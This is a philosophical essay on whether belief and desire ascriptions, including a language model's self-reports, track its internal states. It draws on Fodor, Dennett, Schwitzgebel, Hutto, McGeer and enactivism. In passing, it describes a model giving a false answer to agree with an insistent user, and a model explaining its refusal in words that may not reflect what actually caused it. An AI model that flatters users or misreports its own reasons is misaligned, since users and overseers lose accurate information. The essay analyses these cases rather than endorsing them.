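# Whether ascriptions of belief and desire to language models track their internal states

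## What it means for an ascription to track an internal state

People who use language models describe them in the words they use for each other. They say that a chatbot "thinks" the meeting is on Tuesday, "knows" French or "wants" to help. The models also describe themselves this way. An ascription is a statement that someone or something has a belief, a desire or another state of that kind, and a self-ascription is one that a speaker makes about itself. An ascription tracks an internal state of a model if it depends on that state, so that it would have been different if the state had been different. Whether ascriptions to language models track internal states is partly a question for experiment, and researchers now have several ways to test this. The answer also depends on what one takes a belief to be, which philosophers had debated for decades before today's language models existed.

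### Beliefs, desires and folk psychology

Believing, wanting, hoping and fearing are propositional attitudes, which are stances towards propositions. A proposition is roughly what a declarative sentence expresses. For example, "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. If a farmer hopes that it will rain and a bride fears that it will rain, they have different attitudes towards the same proposition. The proposition is the content of the attitude, and it determines how the world must be for a belief to be true.

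Both the attitude and the content of an ascription matter. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system that represents an earthquake might believe one has happened or have one as its goal, and that anyone concerned with safety needs to know which. A list of the concepts active in the system doesn't even determine the content, since "kill" and "humans" both occur in "don't kill humans".

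Belief and desire differ in their direction of fit. If Priya believes that the shop is open and it is shut, she has made a mistake, and her belief ought to change. If she wants the shop to be open and it is shut, she has made no mistake, but only a change in the shop would satisfy her desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts all such attitudes this way, grouping suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire.

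Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and reasons. For example, if Jay wants to avoid Sally and has heard that she will be at the party, we predict that Jay will stay at home. The philosopher Jerry Fodor stated one of the rules of this practice: if someone wants P, believes that P will not happen unless Q does, and believes that they can bring Q about, then, other things being equal, they will try to bring Q about. Neither the belief nor the desire predicts much alone. Of two people who believe it will rain, one fetches an umbrella and the other, who likes getting wet, goes into the garden, so we have to ascribe beliefs and desires together. People learn this practice from public talk, and developers train language models on a record of that talk.

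### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes the usual design, the transformer. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At first each vector carries information only about its own token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention lets each token's vector draw on the vectors for earlier tokens, and a small network processes the result. In "The capital of Australia is", the vector at "is" comes to carry information about Australia and about capitals. These vectors are the model's activations. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The probability is high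 for "Canberra", lower for "Sydney" and very low for "banana". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A model's weights, the numbers that govern its computation, stay fixed during a conversation, while its activations last only as long as the computation. Chalmers connects this difference to the distinction between dispositional beliefs, which people have even when asleep, and occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. In a neural network, the weights would encode the dispositional beliefs and the activations the occurrent ones. A model that nobody is running has no activations, so if it has a lasting belief about Canberra, that belief is encoded in the weights. The internal state that an ascription might track is the occurrent belief.

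In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous quantity of human text, and they adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including text by people who are wrong. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People or other AI systems rate its responses, and developers adjust the weights again to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. Users then interact with a persona, a character with a manner and a first-person voice. Goldstein and Levinstein note that pretraining favours plausible continuations and post-training favours pleasing ones, and that neither stage directly favours truth. They add, however, that representing the world may be a good way to predict text about it.

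Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The model takes this text back in as input, so the text can affect the answer, but it is not a readout of the model's activations.

### Four accounts of what makes an ascription true

Most philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism, the view that a belief requires an internal state that carries its content and plays the role of a belief. In Fodor's version, an organism believes that P if it stands in a certain computational relation to a mental representation that means that P. Philosophers often say that the representation is in the "belief box", a metaphor meaning that it is ready for use in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what one wants. The same representation in a different role would be a desire or an idle supposition. Fodor also held that these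 representations are sentences in an inner language, but other representationalists, such as Fred Dretske, don't make this claim.

An ascription of belief tracks an internal state if the model's activations contain a state with the right content and the model uses that state as a believer would. It is not enough for the information to be present. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, that computes the position in a board game from the record of moves stored there, although the model itself never computed the position. Researchers therefore edit the supposed representation and check whether the output changes to match. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a strong case that models have representations, but they are less sure that these guide behaviour steadily enough across different prompts to be beliefs.

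Dispositionalists, by contrast, think that a belief consists in having certain dispositions, whatever machinery produces them. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief will go to the fridge when they want a beer, say "yes" if asked whether there is any, and be surprised to find none. On this account, beliefs come in degrees, as personality traits do. A man who sincerely argues that women are as intelligent as men, but is surprised whenever a woman says something clever, is an in-between case, because being ready to say something is only part of believing it.

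In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel offers a reduced notion of belief for machines, "belief*", which leaves out consciousness. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France only if, among other things, it would consistently output that or something equivalent when asked directly, and would frequently do so when the fact is relevant to another question. His full account of belief also includes dispositions to conscious experience, such as feeling surprise rather than only showing it. Anyone who accepts the full account has to settle whether a model is conscious before saying it has beliefs rather than beliefs*, and Schwitzgebel expects no agreement on whether models are conscious for a long time.

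Interpretationism also looks to behaviour, but it ties belief to how an interpreter could make sense of that behaviour. Daniel Dennett argued that one can predict a system from its physics, from what its designers built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have, assuming it will act rationally on them. He called the third approach the intentional stance. On his view, a believer is simply anything whose behaviour this stance predicts reliably and extensively. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applies this to chatbots. Nobody can predict a reply by following billions of parameters, and knowing that developers built a chatbot to converse lets one predict only that its reply will be suitable. To predict what the reply will be, one has to treat the input as a question and the model as having a view of the answer. Dennett also added a rule of parsimony.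 A thermostat may "want" some unspecified thing to have less of some unspecified property, but it has no beliefs about rooms or boilers, because it cannot tell them from anything else.

Donald Davidson's interpreter starts with only a stranger's behaviour and has to work out the stranger's language, beliefs and desires together. David Lewis also gave the interpreter every physical fact about the stranger. Lewis's version was a thought experiment about people, but it is close to the real situation of a researcher who has a language model's weights, although having the weights falls far short of knowing what they mean.

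Interpretationism requires a model's behaviour to be coherent enough to make interpreting it worthwhile. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models show this coherence, while early ones often did not. The main worry is instability, because if a slight rewording of a question changes the model's answer, it is hard to name any belief that the answers express. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest either treating each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or looking for a stable aim behind the varying answers, such as pleasing the user. Dennett and Davidson hold that if two such interpretations fit the behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct.

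Eliminativists reject the question. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that folk psychology is a theory and so could be false. Its laws, such as "whoever fears that p desires that not-p", resemble those of physics but range over propositions instead of numbers. Churchland argues that the theory offers nothing useful on sleep, mental illness or learning, and has barely improved since Sophocles. He expects neuroscience to replace it, in which case scientists would abandon "belief" as they abandoned the crystal spheres once thought to carry the stars. Fodor replied that folk psychology predicts people's behavior far too well to be radically false. Churchland thinks much of that success comes from selective application and forced interpretation.

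If Churchland is right, nothing inside a model could make a belief ascription literally true; at most, the ascription could be useful. He also takes introspective judgements to be learned habits of responding to one's inner states in the terms of a theory, so self-reports based on them are only as good as the theory. A model learns those terms from text, and one can also doubt that it is responding to inner states at all when it uses them. Chalmers takes a milder view, granting that "belief" and "desire" are crude and suggesting that researchers may have to engineer better categories, starting from the "models", "goals" and "probabilities" that engineers already talk about.

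### Three questions about tracking

Saying that an ascription "tracks" an internal state can mean three different things. It can mean that the ascription predicts what the model will do, that it corresponds to an internal state the model uses, or, when the model makes the ascription about itself, that this state caused it to do so.

Accounts of belief and desire differ on whether good predictions of behaviour are enough for an ascription to be correct. For an interpretationist, they are more or less enough, as they are for a dispositionalist who sets consciousness aside. For a representationalist, they are only evidence about what is inside. Not every account requires a believer to be able to report its beliefs. On Dennett's, a dog can believe that its dinner is in the bowl. Davidson requires a believer to behave in ways that an interpreter could make sense of as language, but his interpreter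 still relies on behaviour alone, not on the internal causes of a report. Those causes do, however, determine whether anyone can learn about a model's states by asking it.

In people, the belief that guides an action also typically produces the report of that belief, so we use one word for both roles and seldom need to distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that many philosophers treat certain causal relations as characteristic of belief, including that believing P typically leads to asserting P when conditions favour sincerity. A language model can also produce the same report because its training text contains many examples of people making it, whether or not the model has a belief that guides its actions.

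Suppose a model outputs "I believe Canberra is the capital of Australia." We can then predict that it will answer "Canberra" when a user asks where the Australian parliament sits, correct a user who writes that the capital is Sydney, and book a ticket to Canberra for someone who has to appear before a parliamentary committee. If it does all of this, over many wordings and in several languages, the ascription predicts its behaviour.

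Two quite different models could behave this way. In one, a pattern of activations that represents Canberra as the capital arises whenever the subject comes up, and later layers use it to produce the answer, the correction and the booking. If researchers changed the pattern to represent Sydney as the capital, all three would change. The other model has a patchwork of separate habits for quiz questions, corrections and travel, and changing one leaves the others as they were. The two models behave identically on every prompt that anyone has tried. Schwitzgebel's notion of belief* fits both, as long as the patchwork is robust, while Fodor's account fits only the model with the shared state. In practice, a patchwork is likely to fail on some prompt that nobody thought of, so wide behavioural testing gives indirect evidence about a model's internal states.

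A prediction from the belief alone can also fail even when the model has the shared state. The model might use that state in most conversations and still write "Sydney" because the user insists on Sydney and post-training has rewarded agreement. The interpreter can explain the answer by also ascribing a desire to please, which is reasonable, since people flatter each other too. But an interpreter who adds a new desire after every failed prediction is no longer predicting what the model will write.

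When a model says "I believe Canberra is the capital of Australia", the words "I believe" and "Canberra" may have different causes. "Canberra" may well depend on the internal state, so that changing the state produces "I believe Sydney is the capital of Australia". "I believe" may be there because people use it to make their claims sound modest, and because raters like modest answers. To find out whether the self-ascription tracks the belief *as a belief*, one would have to keep the content fixed and change the attitude, say by making the model unsure about Canberra or having it merely suppose the point for the sake of argument. If the model still says "I believe", the sentence tracks the content of the state but not the fact that it is a belief. I think this is the easiest of the distinctions to miss, because changing the content alone produces a result that looks so impressive.

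When a model plays a persona, an ascription can also predict what the model will say without tracking its internal state. If a user tells a model to play a tourist who is certain that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it will output "I believe Sydney is the capital". Ascribing that belief to the model predicts the tourist's next lines very well. Yet the internal state that represents Canberra as the capital may be intact, and the model may go back to using it as soon as the role-play ends. In that case, the model's output is more like a line read aloud than an assertion.

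Philosophers mark that difference with Moore's paradox. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because anyone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it. Someone who only reads the words off a page does not. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether a speaker called Robin makes sense when she says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", either as her own statement or with the first half read from a worksheet. Reading aloud raised acceptance by 40 points on average, and by 53 with the models' reasoning switched on. For an ordinary sentence in the same setting, the increases were 15 and 6 points.

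So the models are sensitive to the difference between asserting and reading, but they did not seem to arrive at their answers by thinking about what a speaker would do. When asked to play a speaker who has evidence for a claim but does not believe it, the models would only deny the claim. Yet as listeners, they took the paradoxical sentence to come from such a speaker. Their reasoning text tended to apply a remembered rule about the paradox, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned it as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The judgements concern Robin, so they don't show what causes a model to say "I believe" about itself. But they make it easier to see how a model could use the phrase correctly without having a belief.

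Ascriptions of desire are even harder to test than ascriptions of belief. That Canberra is the capital of Australia is a public fact, so researchers know which content to look for and which answers count as errors. They cannot check "I want to help you" in this way, because a desire is not true or false. Post-training also rewards helpful behaviour and often rewards the model for saying that it wants to help. The self-ascription could therefore predict the behaviour very well even if no single internal state produced both.

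## The narrative view of folk psychology

A language model learns to write "I want to help" from text in which people say such things. Children also learn this way of talking from others, and some philosophers think they learn most of folk psychology from it. Even if they do, it takes a further premise to conclude that ascriptions of belief and desire are just a way of talking and don't depend on anything inside a person or a machine. That premise is easier to defend for a language model than for a child.

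### What children learn from stories

The best-known account of this kind is the philosopher Daniel Hutto's, in *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis* (2007). He claims that children normally learn to explain actions by reasons when they hear and discuss stories about people who act for reasons.

Hutto uses "reason" to mean a belief and a desire that fit together. "He left the party because he believed the host had insulted him" mentions only a belief, but the listener understands that he also wanted not to be insulted. Hutto thinks that someone who explains actions this way needs four abilities. They have to understand what believing and wanting are, represent what a person believes or wants, know how beliefs and desires combine to produce action, and allow for a particular person's character, history and circumstances. His hypothesis is about how children learn the last two.

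Children can ascribe single attitudes earlier than this. At about two, they know that different people want different things. Between three and five, most Western children begin to pass false-belief tests. In the original test, children watched the mother of a puppet called Maxi put his chocolate in one cupboard, then move it to another while he was away. The experimenters then asked where Maxi would look for it. The right answer was the first cupboard, and no child between three and four gave it.

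Many psychologists thought a child who passed this test had a complete folk psychology. Hutto disagrees, because a child can ascribe beliefs by a simple rule, such as "if someone sincerely says P, they believe P", without understanding how a belief and a desire together lead someone to act. He compares such a child to a cook who has all the ingredients for a cake but no instructions for mixing them.

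On the narrative view, children learn from stories how to explain actions by beliefs and desires. Little Red Riding Hood wants her grandmother to feel better and thinks a basket of treats will help, so she carries one through the woods. She takes the wolf for her grandmother, and when she realises her mistake she is frightened and runs away. The story shows the child how a desire and a belief produce an action, and how correcting a false belief produces a different action. The adult reading the story asks "Why do you think she did that?" and corrects the child's answer. Other stories repeat the pattern with different characters, so the child also learns that a suspicious character will draw conclusions that a trusting one won't. Hutto thinks that a brain good at completing patterns can easily learn this one from stories without being told a rule, and he points out that simple artificial neural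 networks have learned grammatical structure from examples.

A language model is a far larger network trained on far more stories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2025) reports that models sometimes match people on tests that ask what a character believes or will do, although their scores often drop when researchers change the format. It attributes this ability to regularities in language, not to a built-in theory of mind. This gives Hutto's view a little support, since it suggests that a learner can find the pattern in text, but it doesn't show that children find it the same way. A model reads far more than any child hears, and nobody asks it questions about the stories during pretraining.

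### Why Hutto rejects theory and simulation

Hutto argues mainly against two accounts of how people understand each other. According to theory-theory, folk psychology is a theory about the hidden causes of behaviour, which children either inherit or work out for themselves as scientists would. According to simulation theory, people feed pretend beliefs and desires into their own decision-making and see what decision results. Hutto objects that both accounts presuppose what they should explain. Theory-theorists assume that the child has the principles by which beliefs and desires combine, and simulation theorists assume that the child's own mental states already interact according to those principles. Neither group explains how a child learns to allow for a person's character or circumstances, and both usually just add the phrase "other things being equal".

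Philosophers who think that the theory is inborn can argue that children acquire it too quickly, and from too little evidence, to have learned it from their surroundings. Alvin Goldman remarked that few children have mothers who recite the platitudes of folk psychology. Hutto answers that children don't need recitations, because stories and gossip are full of people acting for reasons. He also doubts that evolution gave our ancestors a device for predicting each other by ascribing beliefs and desires, since people who guess at someone's reasons from the outside often guess wrong.

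He accepts that folk psychology has a structure that can be written down as a set of principles, but this doesn't make it a theory, since chess has rules too and isn't a theory of anything. Children also understand wanting before believing, and both before reasons. The words "want" and "believe" therefore can't get their whole meaning from their places in a theory that the child has yet to acquire.

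On the narrative view, people rely on habits and social roles in most encounters, and turn to beliefs and desires when someone does something puzzling. The most reliable way to learn that person's reasons is to ask. The answer makes the action intelligible, and often justifies it, in terms suited to what the questioner wanted to know. Hutto regards speculation about third parties as a side use of ascribing beliefs and desires, whereas Fodor and Churchland took the main purpose to be explaining and predicting behaviour.

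Suppose a user asks a model to write a rental reference from an employer who doesn't exist. The model declines, and when the user asks why, it writes, "I believed the letter would mislead the landlord, and I don't want to help deceive anyone." This is the kind of explanation Hutto describes, with a belief and a desire that fit together, given in reply to the person who asked. From a person, it would be good evidence of why they declined, because the person explaining the decision is the one who made it.

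Yet Hutto's hypothesis is about how speakers learn to give explanations of this form, and those who have learned can explain other people's actions too. A model that can explain why a letting agent refused to write the letter can explain its own refusal in the same way, without using any information about what caused it. If the two explanations match, the user has learned why people generally refuse to write such letters, but not yet why this model refused.

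### Objections and evidence from other cultures

In a review of Hutto's book *Folk Psychological Narratives*, Deborah Tollefsen doubts that most children get the upbringing the hypothesis requires. Hutto admits he has no precise data on how many such stories children hear, and Tollefsen suspects that many American children hear few of them from an adult who will discuss the characters' motives. She looked through her own children's books and found that they rarely mention reasons. The books about Curious George, a monkey, describe what he does but not what he believes or wants. If a parent has to supply the reason, she argues, the child learns from the parent rather than from the story.

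Hutto can reply that "narrative" covers the act of telling stories as well as the stories themselves, and that it includes gossip and casual talk about why people did things. This meets the objection but makes his hypothesis less distinctive, since it then comes close to the claim that children learn about reasons from conversation. The difference matters little for a language model, because its training text contains plenty of both stories and conversation.

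Evidence from infants raises a different problem. In tests that require no language, children of 25, 15 and even 13 months have seemed to expect people to act on false beliefs, well before stories could have taught them to. Hutto answers that an infant can respond to another person's state of mind without ascribing a belief to them. The evidence for early understanding has also weakened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Schuwerk and colleagues (2025), run across many laboratories, of 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The adults' anticipatory looks depended on whether the person they were watching knew the relevant fact, but the toddlers' looks did not.

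Hutto predicts that cultures with different storytelling practices will also differ in their folk psychology, and there is some evidence that they do. In studies of more than 500 preschoolers in the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany, 80% followed a common sequence, understanding that people can hold different beliefs before understanding that someone may not know a fact. Chinese and Iranian children learned these two things in the opposite order. When reading a picture book, European and American mothers are more likely to say that the bear is sad, while Chinese mothers are more likely to say that the bear has tears on his face. In many Pacific societies, people say that nobody can really know what others think. Researchers who tested Samoan children concluded that it is unclear whether children everywhere begin to understand false beliefs at the same age.

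This evidence is correlational and doesn't single out stories as the cause. In *Narratives, culture, and folk psychology* (2016), Fiebich finds that stories that mention mental states correlate with cultural differences in false-belief understanding but do not seem to play the key role. Fiebich thinks children must acquire words for mental states and change their concepts to pass the false-belief test, and that they probably pass it by using a theory. Fiebich still prefers Hutto's account of how people deal with the variety and ambiguity of everyday life.

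Some of the cultural differences may also come from the tests. The preprint *Developmental Unity of False Belief Understanding Across Cultures* compares 100 children from two rural Namibian communities with 66 children in Leipzig. Children in one of the Namibian communities showed a better understanding of belief when the test used a real person and real objects instead of depictions. In all three groups, children's results on one kind of false-belief task were closely linked to their results on another, as one would expect if they were acquiring a single understanding of belief.

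Hutto can reply that false-belief tests measure whether a child can ascribe a belief, whereas his hypothesis concerns understanding reasons. This is fair, but it leaves him open to Tollefsen's objection that he has changed the subject. Someone who thinks the concept of belief is inborn could accept that people learn from their culture how to use beliefs in explanations. The cross-cultural evidence makes it plausible that public talk influences when and how people use folk psychology, but it does not settle where the concept of belief comes from.

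Other critics, Overgaard and Michael, object that children who learn folk psychology from stories must acquire a theory of mind and not just a practical skill. This objection matters little for language models, since a theory learned from stories would still come from public talk.

### Inner structure and everyday talk

Dewhurst's *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* distinguishes two things that philosophers call "folk psychology". Propositional attitude psychology is the part that deals with beliefs and desires, and Fodor and Churchland both read it literally, as an attempt to describe the structure of the mind. Folk psychological discourse is everything people do to make sense of one another, including predicting behavior from habit, ascribing moods and character traits, fitting actions into the story of someone's life, and telling each other how they ought to behave.

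Dewhurst illustrates the wider practice with a colleague who gets up and walks to the office fridge. Anyone who saw her put chocolate there can guess that she will take it out, and someone who also knows that she is kind can guess that she will share it. "Kind" and "hungry" don't reduce neatly to a belief or a desire. A hungry colleague wants food, but she may also be irritable and keep choosing examples about food.

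Dewhurst draws the distinction because of predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain either revises it or moves the body to make it come true. Propositional attitude psychology, read literally, fits this theory badly. People usually talk as if someone either believes that it is raining or doesn't, while on this theory the brain assigns rain a probability. A single prediction can also serve as both a belief and a desire, because it represents the world and drives action.

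Dewhurst thinks that if the theory is right, scientists will need new terms, but everyone else can go on talking about beliefs, because the everyday practice never depended on describing the brain's structure correctly. He thinks beliefs are real, so he is not an eliminativist, but he takes them to be patterns in what people do and are disposed to do. On his view, scientists therefore shouldn't expect to find them inside anyone's head.

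The model's explanation of its refusal could misdescribe the model's inner structure and still work as everyday talk. Suppose the refusal depended on a single pattern of activations that both registered the request as deceptive and made words of refusal more probable. The model would then have no separate belief and desire for "I believed" and "I don't want" to describe. The user could still predict from the explanation that the model would decline to forge a payslip but might help with an honest letter. If the model would have given a different explanation without that pattern, the explanation would also depend on it, so an ascription can track an internal state while misdescribing its structure.

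### Saying "I believe" as a commitment

In *Mind-making practices* (2015), Victoria McGeer argues that folk psychology is mainly a way of forming and regulating minds, and only secondarily a way of finding out about them. She calls this the regulative view and explains it through chess. A novice has to learn to think and move as the rules and strategies of chess require. She and other players can then understand each other because they all play by the same norms. If her opponent makes a nonsensical move, she thinks one of them has made a mistake, and they sort out who. She doesn't try to work out what other game would explain the move.

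On this view, people learn norms about what to believe on given evidence, what is worth wanting, and what to do given those beliefs and desires. They understand each other so well largely because they hold each other to these norms. People from a very different culture are harder to understand because they have learned somewhat different norms. A squirrel that runs from a barking dog behaves as a rational creature with its needs should, so we can predict it too. But it follows the norms without being aware of them, while people can discuss them and try to live up to them.

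McGeer uses this to explain why we normally take people's word about their own minds. Someone who says "I believe the bridge is safe" has usually been thinking about the bridge, not about herself. She has made up her mind, and by saying so she commits to acting accordingly. If she then refuses to cross, her friends can ask her to explain, and she owes them an excuse or a change of mind. Her authority about her beliefs comes from her ability to keep her words and actions consistent. She keeps that authority despite an occasional lapse, as long as she responds properly when others point it out.

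The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki uses the term mindshaping for the ways people shape each other's minds through imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms. He argues that ascriptions of belief and desire would probably be unreliable unless people had first shaped one another to have similar attitudes in similar circumstances. In a commentary on a book by Krzysztof Posłajko, he suggests that belief might itself be a kind of commitment that a community maintains by holding speakers to what they say. Zawidzki puts shaping first partly because any behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires, and finding the right one would take too much computation to do in real time. Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* questions whether the task is that hard.

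If McGeer and Zawidzki are right, someone may act bravely because she has told everyone that she is brave. Her statement then predicts her behaviour and corresponds to a real disposition, but the disposition depends on the statement. Evidence that what people say about themselves matches what they do therefore can't show which produced the other.

The same could happen after the model explains its refusal. The sentence "I don't want to help deceive anyone" stays in the text the model processes for the rest of the conversation, and it may make further refusals more likely. The model might then act consistently with the explanation even if it had made it up after refusing. A person can normally be held to a declared commitment a week later, but the model's commitment is gone in a new conversation unless the software supplies the earlier text, because the weights haven't changed.

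McGeer's view also suggests a test in which a user objects to the model's explanation with a good argument in some conversations and a bad one in others. A competent participant in the practice would reconsider in response to the good argument and stand by the explanation against the bad one. A model that apologised in every case would fail. Passing the test would show that the model can live up to its explanation, but it wouldn't show what caused the refusal.

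### From public origin to tracking

People learn to talk about belief and desire from public discourse, and on Hutto's view they also learn there how reasons work. Ascriptions could still track internal states, because a word learned this way can refer to something whose nature its users don't know. Children learn the word "gold" from adults who talk about rings, coins and buried treasure. For most of history, nobody who used such a word knew that gold is the element with atomic number 79, but they were still talking about that element, and they were wrong when they applied the word to pyrite.

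Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke explained cases like this with a causal theory of reference, on which a word's initial use, rather than the description people associate with it, fixes what it refers to. Dewhurst reports that William Lycan applied the theory to folk psychology. On Lycan's view, if scientists discover that the states behind what we call beliefs are quite unlike what we imagined, we were talking about those states all along but had false ideas about them.

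Hutto doesn't draw the faulty conclusion either. He says that folk psychology's origin in stories doesn't make it any less able to make sense of particular people. He also borrows from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who imagined a community that at first had no concept of inner thoughts. A man called Jones then explained his neighbours' behaviour by positing inner episodes modelled on speech. Sellars held that these concepts are public and that our ability to report our own inner thoughts builds on them.

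One could complete the argument from public origin by adding that people never use "belief" to refer to anything inside. Dewhurst answers Lycan this way, saying that ascriptions pick out broad patterns of behaviour. Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, argues that people have a holistic, wordless sense of each other's minds and divide it into separate beliefs because they need sentences to communicate it. On this account, speaking of separate beliefs doesn't commit them to separate inner causes. Curry warns against confusing "attitudes of belief", of which he gives a superficial account, with "cognitive states of belief", which may be something deeper.

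Even if "belief" refers only to a pattern of behaviour, ascriptions of belief can depend on an internal state. "Poisonous" describes what a mushroom does to people who eat it, and people can use the word without knowing any chemistry. But they call the death cap poisonous because it has made people ill, and it made them ill because of the toxins inside it. If a model's behaviour depends on an internal state in a similar way, a careful observer's ascriptions will depend on that state too.

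The inference needs the premise that the speaker would have made a particular ascription whatever the internal state had been. A girl who has learned the word "hungry" from her parents might say "I'm hungry" at noon because her stomach is empty, or because everyone else at the table has just said the same. She learned the word the same way in either case, but her statement tracks her hunger only if she would not have said it when full. Her parents could test this by giving her a snack beforehand on some days and seeing whether she still says it.

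The same ascription may also have different causes depending on who makes it. Suppose a researcher has watched the model decline twenty deceptive requests and accept twenty similarly worded honest ones. When she says that it didn't want to deceive the landlord, her statement depends on this difference in its behaviour, and therefore on whatever inside the model produces the difference. The model can write the same statement based only on the request and the refusal.

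Training on public discourse makes the missing premise more plausible if that training would teach the model the same ascription whether or not the model had the state. In the cases of gold and hunger, the thing itself played a part in the learning, since people handled pieces of gold and parents told their daughter she was hungry when she hadn't eaten. In pretraining, a model learns "I want" mostly from people writing about themselves. Those people's desires helped cause the sentences, but the model's activations did not. Similarly, someone who knows gold only from books may talk about it well and still be unable to tell whether a ring is gold.

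Refusals are a clear example of this. Human writing often describes people who refuse to do something because it would be dishonest, and raters are likely to prefer a principled explanation to a strange one. If the model had refused because the request contained the word "fake", it could easily have given the same explanation.

The inference is weaker when the right self-ascription depends on the model's own state and public text doesn't supply it. For example, developers could reward a model for writing "I'm not sure" before wrong answers and "I'm sure" before right ones. The phrases would still come from public talk, but books don't list the questions this model gets wrong, so it would do best by relying on something in its activations that differs between its right and wrong answers. It might also do fairly well by judging how hard a question would be for most people, in which case "I'm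 not sure" would track the question's difficulty rather than the model's state.

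## Radical enactivism and mental content

Radical enactivists would object to saying that a pattern in a model's activations "represents" how reliable its answer is, even if the pattern differs between right and wrong answers. In *Radicalizing enactivism*, Hutto and Myin (2013) argue that most of what people and animals do involves no mental content, and that only minds that have absorbed the practices of a community have such content. This view is broader than Hutto's claim that children learn from stories how to explain actions by reasons, because it concerns where any thought gets its content.

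Enactivism began as a reaction against the idea that the mind works like a digital computer. Van den Herik (2014), in *Why Radical Enactivism is not Radical Enough*, describes this older view, cognitivism. According to cognitivism, someone who sees a tomato applies the concepts "round" and "red" to signals from the senses, and acts successfully if the resulting description is accurate. Enactivists think instead that perceiving and acting form a loop. A fielder who runs so that a high ball seems to climb at a steady rate will reach the place where it comes down without working out where that is. She has to keep responding to the ball, but enactivists see no need for a description of its path inside her head.

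In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin hold that what they call basic minds have no content. Animals and infants have basic minds, and adults use theirs for things like catching a ball. Roberts points out in a review that the book opposes both cognitivists and those enactivists who still allow content in perception.

### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin's name for the difficulty of explaining content scientifically is the Hard Problem of Content. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

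1. A state has content only if it presents the world as being some way, so that it can be true or false, or at least accurate or inaccurate.
2. The information that natural science finds in an organism is covariation, in which one thing varies reliably with another.
3. Covariation alone does not make anything true or false.
4. So showing that an organism's states covary with its surroundings does not explain how they could have content.

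The rings in a tree trunk covary with the tree's age. If a drought stops the tree from growing a ring one year, a forester who counts the rings will get its age wrong. The error is the forester's, because the rings never presented the tree as any particular age. In *The given and the hard problem of content*, Salis (2022) compares this argument, that covariation alone does not amount to content, with one by Wilfrid Sellars, who held that perceptual episodes cannot justify knowledge by themselves because justification also requires concepts.

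These four steps do not yet show that basic minds lack content, since something other than covariation might supply it. Hutto and Myin's thesis also depends on rejecting the naturalistic theories of content that others have offered, as a review of their second book, *Evolving Enactivism*, points out. The most important of these theories is teleosemantics, which says that a state gets its content partly from its function. Frogs have a certain visual state because it helped their ancestors catch flies. When that state leads a frog to shoot its tongue at a speck of dirt, it has failed to perform its function, and a teleosemanticist says that the frog misrepresented the dirt as a fly. The state's function supplies the standard of correctness that covariation lacks.

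Hutto and Myin accept that the frog's response has a function and can misfire, but they deny that it has content. Van den Herik summarizes their view as teleosemantics without the semantics. Natural selection may explain why the frog targets flies, but it does not settle whether the frog's state describes its target as a fly, as food or as a small dark thing that moves. All three descriptions fit what the frog's ancestors ate. When the frog responds to a moving speck of dirt, it misrepresents the speck under the first two descriptions but not the third. Whether it has misrepresented anything therefore depends on which description is correct, and nothing in the frog determines that. Hutto and Myin conclude that the frog responds to flies without describing them, which they call ur-intentionality.

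A teleosemanticist can reply that the example shows only that the frog's content is vague, not that it is absent. In *The Hard Problem of Content*, Miłkowski (2015) argues that naturalistic theories solved the problem long ago, because the good ones never relied on covariation alone. If he is right, the radical enactivist argument defeats only the simplest theories of content.

### How public practices could produce content

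If basic minds have no content, people must acquire the ability to have contentful beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. In *The natural origins of content*, Hutto and Satne (2015) suggest that philosophers stop trying to reduce content to something physical or biological. They want to explain how contentful thinking arose among creatures whose minds had no content.

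John Haugeland compared theories of intentionality to players on the bases of a baseball field. Some philosophers look for content in an organism's inner states, some in the way observers interpret its behaviour, and others in the norms of its community. Hutto and Satne want to combine these approaches. *Behaviourism Redux* explains that, on their proposal, the philosophers who study inner states are best placed to say what an organism's responses target. Social and cultural history then explains how people came to ascribe content to one another, especially in language.

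A toddler sees a fox and says "dog," and her father tells her it is a fox. Her excitement at the fox was neither true nor false, but her word was wrong by a standard that he and other speakers maintain. As she learns to correct herself and to question what others say, she becomes able to think things that are true or false.

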